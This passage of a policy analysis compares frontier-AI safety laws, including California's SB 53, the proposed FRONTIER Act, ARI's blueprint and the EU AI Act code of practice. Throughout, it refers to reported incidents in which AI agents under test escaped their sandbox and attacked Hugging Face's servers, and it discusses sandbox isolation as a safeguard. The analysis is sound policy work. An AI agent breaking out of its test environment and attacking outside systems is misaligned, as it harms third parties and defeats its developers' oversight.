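If the attorney general did sue, the court would first have to decide what OpenAI's framework meant. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. A judgment against OpenAI would establish only that the company had broken its promise. SB 53 does not require anyone to decide whether a model with strong hacking skills and uncertain autonomy should have those safeguards.

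A regulator could have prevented most of this dispute by requiring each framework to state what triggers a safeguard, how the developer tests for the trigger, and what the developer does when the test is inconclusive. The regulator would not have had to choose the safeguards itself.

### Federal documents as a substitute

One provision of SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the Act, designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent to the Act's reporting rules. The federal standard must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, and its reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter.

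A developer that wants to use the designated document declares this to the office. It then complies with California's reporting duty as long as it meets the federal standard, and violates California law if it fails to meet that standard. Guidance is not normally binding, but it would therefore bind a developer that chose this route.

The provision covers only incident reporting. Even if a federal agency published excellent guidance on frameworks, SB 53 would still require developers to write and follow their own. The office does not appear to have designated anything so far. Tam notes that the bipartisan proposals in Congress, some of which would require incident reports, have not yet become law.

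### How specific a minimum can be

An agency with power over the content of frameworks can require a process or particular measures, as with any duty. It can also regulate only what the framework says, in either of two ways:

- a subject requirement: the framework must explain how the developer isolates its agents;
- a precision requirement: the framework must state the measures, what triggers them and who is responsible, clearly enough for an outsider to check.

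If a regulator only required frameworks to address isolation, a developer could comply by writing "isolation appropriate to the risk." Requiring a precise description would rule out that phrase, but a developer could still comply by describing a weak sandbox exactly. Requiring a process, such as a test attack, would expose some weak sandboxes, though OpenAI had tested its own before the July incident. A regulator that requires particular measures decides part of what counts as adequate, and takes responsibility if it has chosen the wrong ones.

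The agency can choose differently for each subject, for example by fixing the details of incident reporting but not the methods of capability testing.

A precision requirement is a good place for a new agency to start. The agency can apply it to every subject at once, because checking whether a promise is clear takes less technical knowledge than deciding what the promise should be. The requirement also makes later audits more useful and gives the agency a detailed record of what developers do.

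### Whom the FRONTIER Act would cover

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would give this work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

The bill adds duties as companies grow. Any company that has trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over the previous 36 months, would also have to write a framework, submit to audits and register. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, would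 also have to hire a licensed IVO to assess adequacy.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | One year after enactment |
| Size of company that must write one | Over $500 million revenue a year | Over $500 million revenue a year | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months |
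| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation for each day it continues |
| Who can add detail | The legislature | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Under Secretary |

Because the federal bill's penalty applies daily, it could be much larger than SB 53's, despite the similar headline figures. A 30-day breach could cost up to $30 million under the federal bill, but $1 million under SB 53 if the court treated it as one violation.

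Counting spending as well as revenue covers companies that California's SB 53 misses. A laboratory that earns $100 million a year and spends $1 billion on AI would be a large developer under the bill but not under SB 53. A laboratory that spends as much but sells nothing would have no framework duty under either. Anthropic's June 2026 legislative framework would apply to companies that train very large models and either earn $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The laboratory with no sales would meet the spending test.

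The FRONTIER Act covers unreleased models, so a research prototype like the one behind the July incident would be covered if its developer had used enough compute. Small but capable models like o1-mini could fall outside the Act. The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the compute.

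ARI would start with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, together with $100 million a year in training spending. Under its proposal, the regulator would have to review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a test of what a model can do.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also define incidents differently. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the attack on Hugging Face probably would not have qualified on that ground. The FRONTIER Act would make any loss of control reportable, though it does not define "loss of control."

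### Rules first, frameworks second

Section 3 of the bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days from enactment to issue "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks". The Under Secretary must publish a proposal, invite comments, and then issue final rules that address every subject listed in section 4. The rules must then be reviewed at least once a year. The bill does not specify how demanding the rules should be, so the Under Secretary could apparently use any of the four kinds of requirement.

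Section 4 gives large developers one year from enactment to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. A company that first qualifies later has 90 days. The framework has to cover nine subjects:

1. the use of widely accepted practices for reducing risk;
2. thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
3. how the developer assesses models against them;
4. decisions to release a model or use it internally;
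5. assessment by third parties;
6. updates to the framework;
7. security of model weights;
8. response to incidents;
9. internal governance.

By the same one-year date, and every year after that, the developer must also hire an independent auditor. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, the fee may not depend on the result, and the developer must give the auditor access to its unredacted records. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework and explains any material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of it.

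An auditor hired on the day the framework is due has almost no conduct to examine. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing the report. The first audit to cover a full year of conduct may therefore arrive two or more years after enactment.

There is a more serious gap between the two sections. The penalty applies to violations of section 4, which sets out what a framework must contain but doesn't include any reference to the minimum requirements that the Under Secretary issues under section 3. If those requirements called for separate credentials for each agent, a developer could publish a framework that covered all nine subjects but left out separate credentials, and argue that it owed no penalty.

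The sponsors evidently meant to connect the two. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* states that frameworks must conform to the section 3 minimum requirements. But a court would start from the statute, and a sponsor's summary might not persuade it to impose a penalty that the text does not clearly provide. Adding one phrase to section 4 would solve the problem.

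### What happens if the rules are late

Suppose the bill had become law on 1 July 2027.

| Date | Rules on time | Rules six months late |
|---|---|---|
| 28 December 2027 | Under Secretary issues final rules | No final rules |
| 28 June 2028 | Developers have had the rules for six months | Under Secretary issues final rules |
| 1 July 2028 | Frameworks due; developers register and hire their first auditor | The same |
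| Time to prepare | **186 days** | **3 days** |
| 1 July 2029 | Second audit and first yearly review of the framework due | The same |

All of the delay comes out of the developers' time, because their deadline runs from enactment and not from the rules.

A six-month delay is plausible. Someone has to appoint the Under Secretary, who then has to hire staff, publish a proposal and read the comments. The same 180-day deadline also applies to rules on licensing IVOs and criteria for when a change to a model or framework is significant. The bill authorises no money for this work except registration fees, which pay only for the register.

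In June, Obernolte and Trahan had circulated an earlier, more generous discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) says the draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, which was then receiving $15 million.

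If the agency finalized its requirements late, developers would already have read the proposal and could start from that. But an agency can change its proposal after reading comments, and a company that built its controls around the draft might have to rebuild some of them.

Federal administrative law also usually requires 30 days between a rule's publication and the date it takes effect, so rules published on 28 June would normally apply from 28 July. Developers would have to publish a framework on 1 July, when only the statute applied, then revise it four weeks later and publicly justify any material change. Many would sensibly publish a vague framework in July and wait for the rules to take effect.

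The bill handles timing better elsewhere. A change to the coverage thresholds can't take effect until 180 days after the final regulation. The deadline for very large developers to hire an IVO runs from the date the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take on the work.

The framework rules could work the same way, with each new minimum requirement applying 180 days after publication. In the late case, that would be 25 December 2028. Developers would still need a framework covering the nine subjects from 1 July, even if the agency were slow to set minimum requirements.

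### A floor that only rises

ARI's blueprint, published in August 2026, would have the government define adequacy itself. Each framework would have to cover five areas of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
- offensive cyber capability;
- automated AI research and development;
- harmful manipulation, such as influence operations by foreign states;
- autonomy, including misalignment and loss of control.

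For each area, the developer would have to explain how it evaluates the risk and why its methods are sufficient. It would also have to set thresholds for action based on a model's behaviour or test results, and state when it would notify the authorities and under what conditions it would stop development or deployment. Thresholds like these would have made the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute less likely.

The regulator would then review its minimum standards periodically, drawing on developers' commitments and research, CAISI's analysis, independent studies and government examiners' findings. Developers would supply information but would not write the standards. The regulator would not base the standards on average industry practice, so if one company showed that a stronger measure worked, the regulator could require it of every developer at the next review.

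This partly addresses the worry that developers will keep their practices cheap if they expect those practices to become the rule. One careful company would be enough to raise the standard, and it might welcome the added cost to its competitors. Other developers would have to show why the same measure would not work for them.

Under ARI's proposal, no new set of standards could offer less protection than the last. ARI separates technical requirements from the margin of safety they provide, so the regulator could drop an outdated method if its replacement protected the public at least as well. This would avoid a statute that still requires reinforcement learning from human feedback after researchers have found something better.

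The distinction depends on being able to measure the margin. For isolation, a tester can count how often agents escape from the old and new sandboxes. For alignment, there is no accepted measure, so a regulator would struggle to prove that a cheaper method was equally safe, and an early mistake could become permanent. In the earlier worked example, a regulator that mistakenly required a care level of 30 could not easily return to the right level of 20. ARI's scheme would limit the damage because all of it would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

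ARI also proposes halting further development or deployment while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute. A developer would then have no reason to prolong the dispute. But a regulator could delay a model simply by disagreeing with its developer, so the rule would need a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal it.

The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements would be less protected, because the Under Secretary would have to review them every year and could weaken them. For the largest developers, a private IVO would first judge whether a framework is adequate, whereas ARI wants government examiners to do this.

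### State law under the FRONTIER Act

Section 9 of the bill as introduced would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules for businesses that use AI, their protections for minors, and control over what their own agencies buy. A hospital could still sue for negligence if an escaped AI agent wrecked its computers.

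It is unclear what "new" means. California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new because the law has been in force since January 2026, but Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the statutes the clause is aimed at. If the sponsors want to displace those laws, they could list them in the bill.

The timing is a worse problem. Section 9 has no separate start date, so it would apply from enactment, a year before the federal framework duty. In the example above, if "new" includes existing laws, California would have to stop enforcing its framework duty on 1 July 2027, and the federal replacement would begin on 1 July 2028. Developers might have no enforceable duty to keep the promises in their frameworks during that year. Congress could avoid this by displacing each state duty only when the matching federal duty begins.

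The clause is also strangely narrow in one respect, because a state order to use separate credentials for each agent is not obviously a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. The bill might therefore stop a state from requiring a public framework but let it dictate security measures directly.

The June draft had a wider clause that would have displaced, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), this could cover all three frontier laws. The July bill covers fewer subjects but has no end date.

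### The dispute over preemption

The White House argued in its March 2026 legislative framework that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

Industry groups put more weight on cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption of state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The figure also covers state AI laws in general, of which the association counted 131 in 2025, so it is little help in estimating the cost of three statutes that apply to a handful of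 very large companies.

The association's chief executive, Matt Schruers, made a related argument at a conference on 1 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He warned that states could define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules would burden smaller businesses most. Differing definitions are a problem for frontier developers too, as the two tests for loss of control show. The point about small businesses hardly applies, because none of them trains a model with 10^26 operations.

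Many state legislators object that Congress would block them from acting before taking adequate action itself. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 of them, from 42 states, signed a letter against the three-year freeze in the June draft. They expected technology companies to use the freeze in court to challenge other state laws. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who signed the letter, said at the December conference that three years "is a lifetime in AI". His bill on frontier developers had failed in the Utah Senate after the White House opposed it, and he plans to reintroduce it.

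The administration has also tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 an executive order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that some of those laws already conflict with federal law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The center's director, Alan Butler, wants a federal law, but only if it matches the strongest state protections.

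ARI proposes a compromise that lawyers call floor preemption. Complying with the federal standard would satisfy any state requirement that is equivalent or less demanding, but states could still require more.

A federal floor, which lets states set more protective rules, removes the objection that Congress is freezing the law, but it brings back some of the uncertainty that preemption is supposed to remove. Someone has to decide which state laws are more protective. A state deadline of 15 days for incident reports is plainly less demanding than a federal deadline of 72 hours. But if a state requires reports within 24 hours, and only for incidents that injure someone, its deadline is stricter and its scope is narrower. A developer might not know which law governs until a court rules. Congress could reduce this uncertainty by requiring the regulator to publish a decision on each state law,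 or by specifying that laws be compared one duty at a time.

### Congress after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the old Congress ends in early January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

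Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act was one of two House plans that appeared on 19 November. Her new summary replaces the preemption clause with a federal minimum, so more protective state laws would survive. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

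The other plan is the SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a bill that would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law. The White House opposed Fiefia's bill in Maloy's state, Utah, and she stresses that the act leaves room for the state to set its own safeguards. The sponsors were still taking advice on the bill's wording.

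Both plans therefore accept stronger state laws, unlike the July version of the FRONTIER Act. In November, there was no published text for either plan showing whether the minimum requirements bind developers or what happens if the regulator is late.

Other members of Congress have made different proposals. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) covers principles from the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bipartisan House bill that would require government review before release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed on 30 November requiring companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders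 would go further and ban superintelligent AI.

A bill is more likely to pass with Republican support. Even if every Democrat voted for it, supporters would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and, if every member voted, 31 Republicans in the House. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings in areas that interest both parties, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

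Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that in early December there was still no clear agreement on which ideas a final bill should contain or whether it should displace state law. A developer planning for 2027 therefore has to work from the state statutes. Even if Congress passed a law in the first half of 2027, a timetable like the FRONTIER Act's would not require a federal framework until 2028.

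## Issuing guidance and a code of practice: the European Union

Developers that offer their models in the European Union already have safety duties that a regulator can enforce. The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, states those duties in general terms. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then published a code of practice and guidelines to spell out what the duties require.

### The duties in the AI Act

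The Act regulates "providers", companies that develop a general-purpose AI model and put it on the EU market. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", which is broader than catastrophic risk because it also includes serious effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole.

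The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate others, as the law firm Steptoe explains. A provider can contest the classification. The 10^25 threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act.

*Article 55* of the Act requires providers of these models to:

- evaluate the model with methods "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing;
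- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from its development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay";
- give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity.

Article 55 requires developers to mitigate risk, so a developer that follows a weak framework can comply with SB 53 and still breach Article 55. But the article does not specify how much risk may remain after mitigation, what level of security is adequate, or how many days amount to undue delay.

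### How experts wrote the code

Article 56 required the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to have codes of practice ready by 2 May 2025. The office appointed independent experts to lead four working groups, three of them on safety and security. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the three.

The experts circulated successive drafts. Participants had until 15 January 2025 to comment on the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) followed in March, with another survey and workshops for providers. This process let developers share their knowledge of methods without controlling the text.

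The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, 69 days after the Act's deadline. The second draft included key performance indicators, which might have helped outsiders check a developer's work, but the final safety chapter has none.

On 1 August the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Article 56 would have let the Commission make common rules itself if the experts had not finished by 2 August or if the AI Office had found the code inadequate.

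### What the safety chapter specifies

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains ten commitments, each divided into measures.

| Commitment | What the code fixes | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Its contents; completion two weeks before release; a review at least every 12 months | The safeguards that the framework describes |
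| 2. Identifying risks | Four risks that all must cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Which other risks are systemic, and which scenarios to study |
| 3. Analysing risks | Evaluations, risk estimates, monitoring after release and access for outside evaluators | The methods; an estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate" |
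| 4. Accepting risks | Measurable risk tiers, a safety margin, and no going ahead if the risk is unacceptable | Where the tiers lie, how wide the margin is and what is acceptable |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Enough robustness against people who try to defeat them | Which mitigations to use; the code lists eight kinds as examples |
| 6. Security | The attackers to defend against at a minimum, and a list of controls | Other controls that achieve the same objectives |
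| 7. Model reports | Detailed contents, delivery by release, and six-monthly updates for the most capable models | The argument that the risk is acceptable |
| 8. Responsibility | Four roles in managing risk, spread across the company | Staffing, budgets and how to promote a "healthy risk culture" |
| 9. Serious incidents | Contents of reports, and deadlines from two to 15 days | How deeply to investigate |
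| 10. Documentation | Records kept for at least ten years | How much to publish, beyond summaries where these help to reduce risk |

The code is most specific on security and incident reporting.

The developer must at least protect its model against insiders and against attackers roughly equal to a group of ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It has to defend against foreign states only if it expects them to attack. The listed controls include at least 256-bit encryption and a check at least every six months on who may access model weights. A developer can replace a listed control if it explains how the alternative meets the same objective.

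Deadlines for incident reports start when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A cyberattack by a model is therefore reportable even if nobody is hurt.

The code specifies who tests a model in more detail than how they test it. Independent outsiders must evaluate each systemic risk, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. The code treats at least 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. After release, the developer must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

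Much of the rest depends on the terms "appropriate" and "state of the art". The code defines best practice as what providers of these models accept as best, and state of the art as going beyond that. A developer that only copies its competitors may therefore fall short, as the tugboat owners did in *T.J. Hooper*. Even with the definition, its lawyers still have to find out where the forefront of research is.

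### Who decides which risk is acceptable

Before releasing a model, a signatory must decide whether each systemic risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. To do this, it defines risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It explains how it will use the tiers and compares the model with them, allowing a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and then assess the risk again.

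Suppose two developers have models that can find and exploit unknown software flaws without help. The first sets a tier at that ability, which requires strict access controls before release, and sets another tier above it. The second sets its only tier at the ability to shut down a national power grid. Both can test their models against their tiers and report that one tier remains unreached, but only the first developer restricts its model.

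The second developer may not have complied, because it must also justify its tier. Its report to the AI Office must explain in detail why the risk is acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. The AI Office can reject the explanation, but the code sets no level of risk against which to judge the developer's choice.

The drafters had no expert consensus on such a level to draw on, and a wrong number would have been hard to defend. But leaving the choice to developers means that the companies that gain most from a release decide first whether it is safe enough.

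The AI Office may also see the reasons too late to influence the release. A signatory can deliver its report on the day the model goes on the market. If the office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can deliver the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it provides an interim report with the main reasons.

### How the code deals with isolation

OpenAI signed the code, so its agents' attack on Hugging Face is a test of whether the code would have helped the engineer who designed the sandbox.

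The code mentions sandboxes once, in an appendix on insider threats, as a way to stop a model from copying its own weights out of the company. The July agents attacked somebody else's servers, which is a different danger. The appendix also gives no guidance on shared package servers, separate credentials or live monitoring of tests.

The code also makes isolation more important. Signatories must draw out a model's full abilities with state-of-the-art methods, and their testers should have access, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. OpenAI did something similar when it switched off safeguards for ExploitGym. The code requires "appropriate security measures for the evaluations", but that passage concerns the security of the model.

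Other measures would have applied less directly. Every signatory must assess four risks, including loss of control, and mitigations must cover a model's entire life, including development. A near miss can require a developer to review its framework, so the warning signs in late May might have triggered a review. An engineer could conclude from these provisions that isolation matters, but they do not specify how much isolation to build.

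### What a signatory gains

A developer gains very little from signing the code unless it also follows it. If it does, it can use the code to show the AI Office that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other ways of showing compliance. The Act also requires the Commission to consider commitments made under a code when it sets a fine.

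The code's objectives state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission can find that a developer left a systemic risk unmitigated even if it accepts that the developer carried out every measure. The code also does not protect developers from private claims, which depend mainly on national law because the EU has shelved its plans for special AI liability rules.

A harmonised standard would give developers more legal assurance than a code of practice. European standards bodies write these technical documents at the Commission's request. A developer that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the authority starts by assuming it has met the duties the standard covers.

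| Route | What the developer has to show | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | That it carried out the code's measures | It may rely on the code, but the Commission can still find a breach |
| Harmonised standard | That it meets the standard | Presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the duty |
| Neither | That its own methods are an adequate alternative | The Commission assesses those methods, with no presumption |

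No harmonised standard for models with systemic risk appears to exist yet. The standards bodies have focused on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring, and even that work has run late. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until those standards were ready. Under Article 55, developers can rely on the code only until a harmonised standard is published. The Act's strongest protection, which comes from following such a standard, is therefore still unavailable, and developers can use the code in the meantime.

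### Guidelines for companies that modify a model

Eight days after the code, the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). They give the Commission's interpretation of whom the Act covers and address whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model becomes a provider with its own duties.

A company that modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines presume a significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, a company that uses more than 1 × 10^25 to modify it becomes a provider. Because the original in this example has systemic risk, the company also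 takes on all the systemic-risk duties and has to notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

Often the modifier will not know how much compute the original model took. If it can't estimate the figure either, it uses a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, as the threshold instead, according to the law firm Freshfields. A company that used 5 × 10^24 to modify the model in this example would be over the threshold if it could not estimate the original compute, and under it if it could. Modifiers therefore have a reason to ask the original developer for the figure, but the developer has no similar reason to provide it.

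The threshold never applies to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that anything the developer later builds on its large pre-training run counts as the same model, so the developer can't escape its duties by calling an update a new product.

The one-third test can miss dangerous changes, because someone can strip a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the compute that trained it. Another law firm, Slaughter and May, describes the one-third figure as only indicative, which would let the Commission treat a small but dangerous modification as significant. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and gives the one-third test as the specific case. A company that had stripped out safeguards would cite that passage in its defence.

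### Who signed, and the objections

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Neither Meta nor the Chinese developer DeepSeek is on the list.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

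He had a point about scope. Article 55, for example, requires evaluations but doesn't mention outside evaluators, while the code makes them the norm and regulates how soon they can publish. The Commission answers that the code is voluntary and that developers can show compliance by other means.

A developer that refuses to sign the code may still be held to its contents. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the AI Office's first questions to companies. He infers that the office expects them either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, the code is becoming the standard even for companies that rejected it. That makes the duty more predictable, but it strengthens Meta's complaint, because no legislature voted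 on the code.

Meta's other complaint, about uncertainty, is a weaker reason not to sign. A developer that does not sign has only the open-ended wording of Article 55 to go by and must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. However, it is free to choose those methods, and it avoids commitments that the Commission could later hold against it.

Civil-society groups worried more about enforcement. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that, just before the Commission's enforcement powers began, researchers and campaigners sent a letter urging it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, thought the first three to six months would set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to focus on the few developers with the most capable models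 and not wait for a major incident. A Commission official replied that the office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers while monitoring the market.

### How much notice developers had

The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

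| Document | Published | Days before the duties applied | Days before enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | 10 July 2025 | 23 | 388 |
| Guidelines on scope | 18 July 2025 | 15 | 380 |
| Adequacy assessment | 1 August 2025 | 1 | 366 |
| Guidelines on AI-generated content | 20 July 2026 | 13 | 13 |

Twenty-three days was too short for a developer to implement the code from scratch. Advertising for outside evaluators for 20 business days and then giving them 20 business days to work would alone have taken eight weeks. Developers had seen the drafts, but until 1 August they could not be sure that the Commission would accept the final text.

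The delay did much less harm because providers had a year before enforcement began. In a statement carried by EUbusiness, the Commission promised to spend that year helping providers comply, especially those that adhered to the code. Mätzler recalls a very cooperative approach during that time.

Companies that label AI-generated content had no such year before enforcement. From 2 August 2026, chatbots have to identify themselves as automated, and deepfakes need labels. Enforcement of the Act began the same day, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These companies therefore received guidance only 13 days before they could be fined. They could also sign a separate code of practice, and more than 180 organisations did.

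Some guidance for frontier developers is arriving only after enforcement has begun. On 28 October 2026, 87 days into enforcement, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which interprets the commitment on who manages risk within a company. It includes a detailed checklist for the commitment's first measure, which requires clear responsibilities, because that measure needed the most clarification.

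The measure was already one of the most detailed in the code. It describes an arrangement that the code presumes sufficient, in which, for example, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. Even detailed text needs interpreting, and a regulator that publishes a code should plan for that work before the first fines are possible.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

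The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures and restrict a model's availability in the EU. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching the duties. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that the same maximum applies to a provider that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer.

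The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. Most of the requests concerned missing summaries of training data. A smaller group of advanced developers had to answer questions about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026).

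One of the security questions was whether models run in environments they can't break out of, according to a speech by Virkkunen reported in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. This is closer to the isolation problem than anything in the code. But the question does not specify which answers are good enough, and the Commission has not published the replies.

In October the Commission turned to the summer's incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to the French technology site KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

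Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published in early December, cites unnamed people who expect formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. It has not announced a fine under these rules.

### Whether the Act covers internal testing

Any case about the July attack would first have to settle whether the Act applied, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament argue that this exemption leaves Europeans unprotected during testing, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* One of the four, Brando Benifei, led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act.

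Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, rejected this, saying the Commission could enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a developer's loss of control affected the EU's internal market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a slightly different account from another official, who said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the European market.

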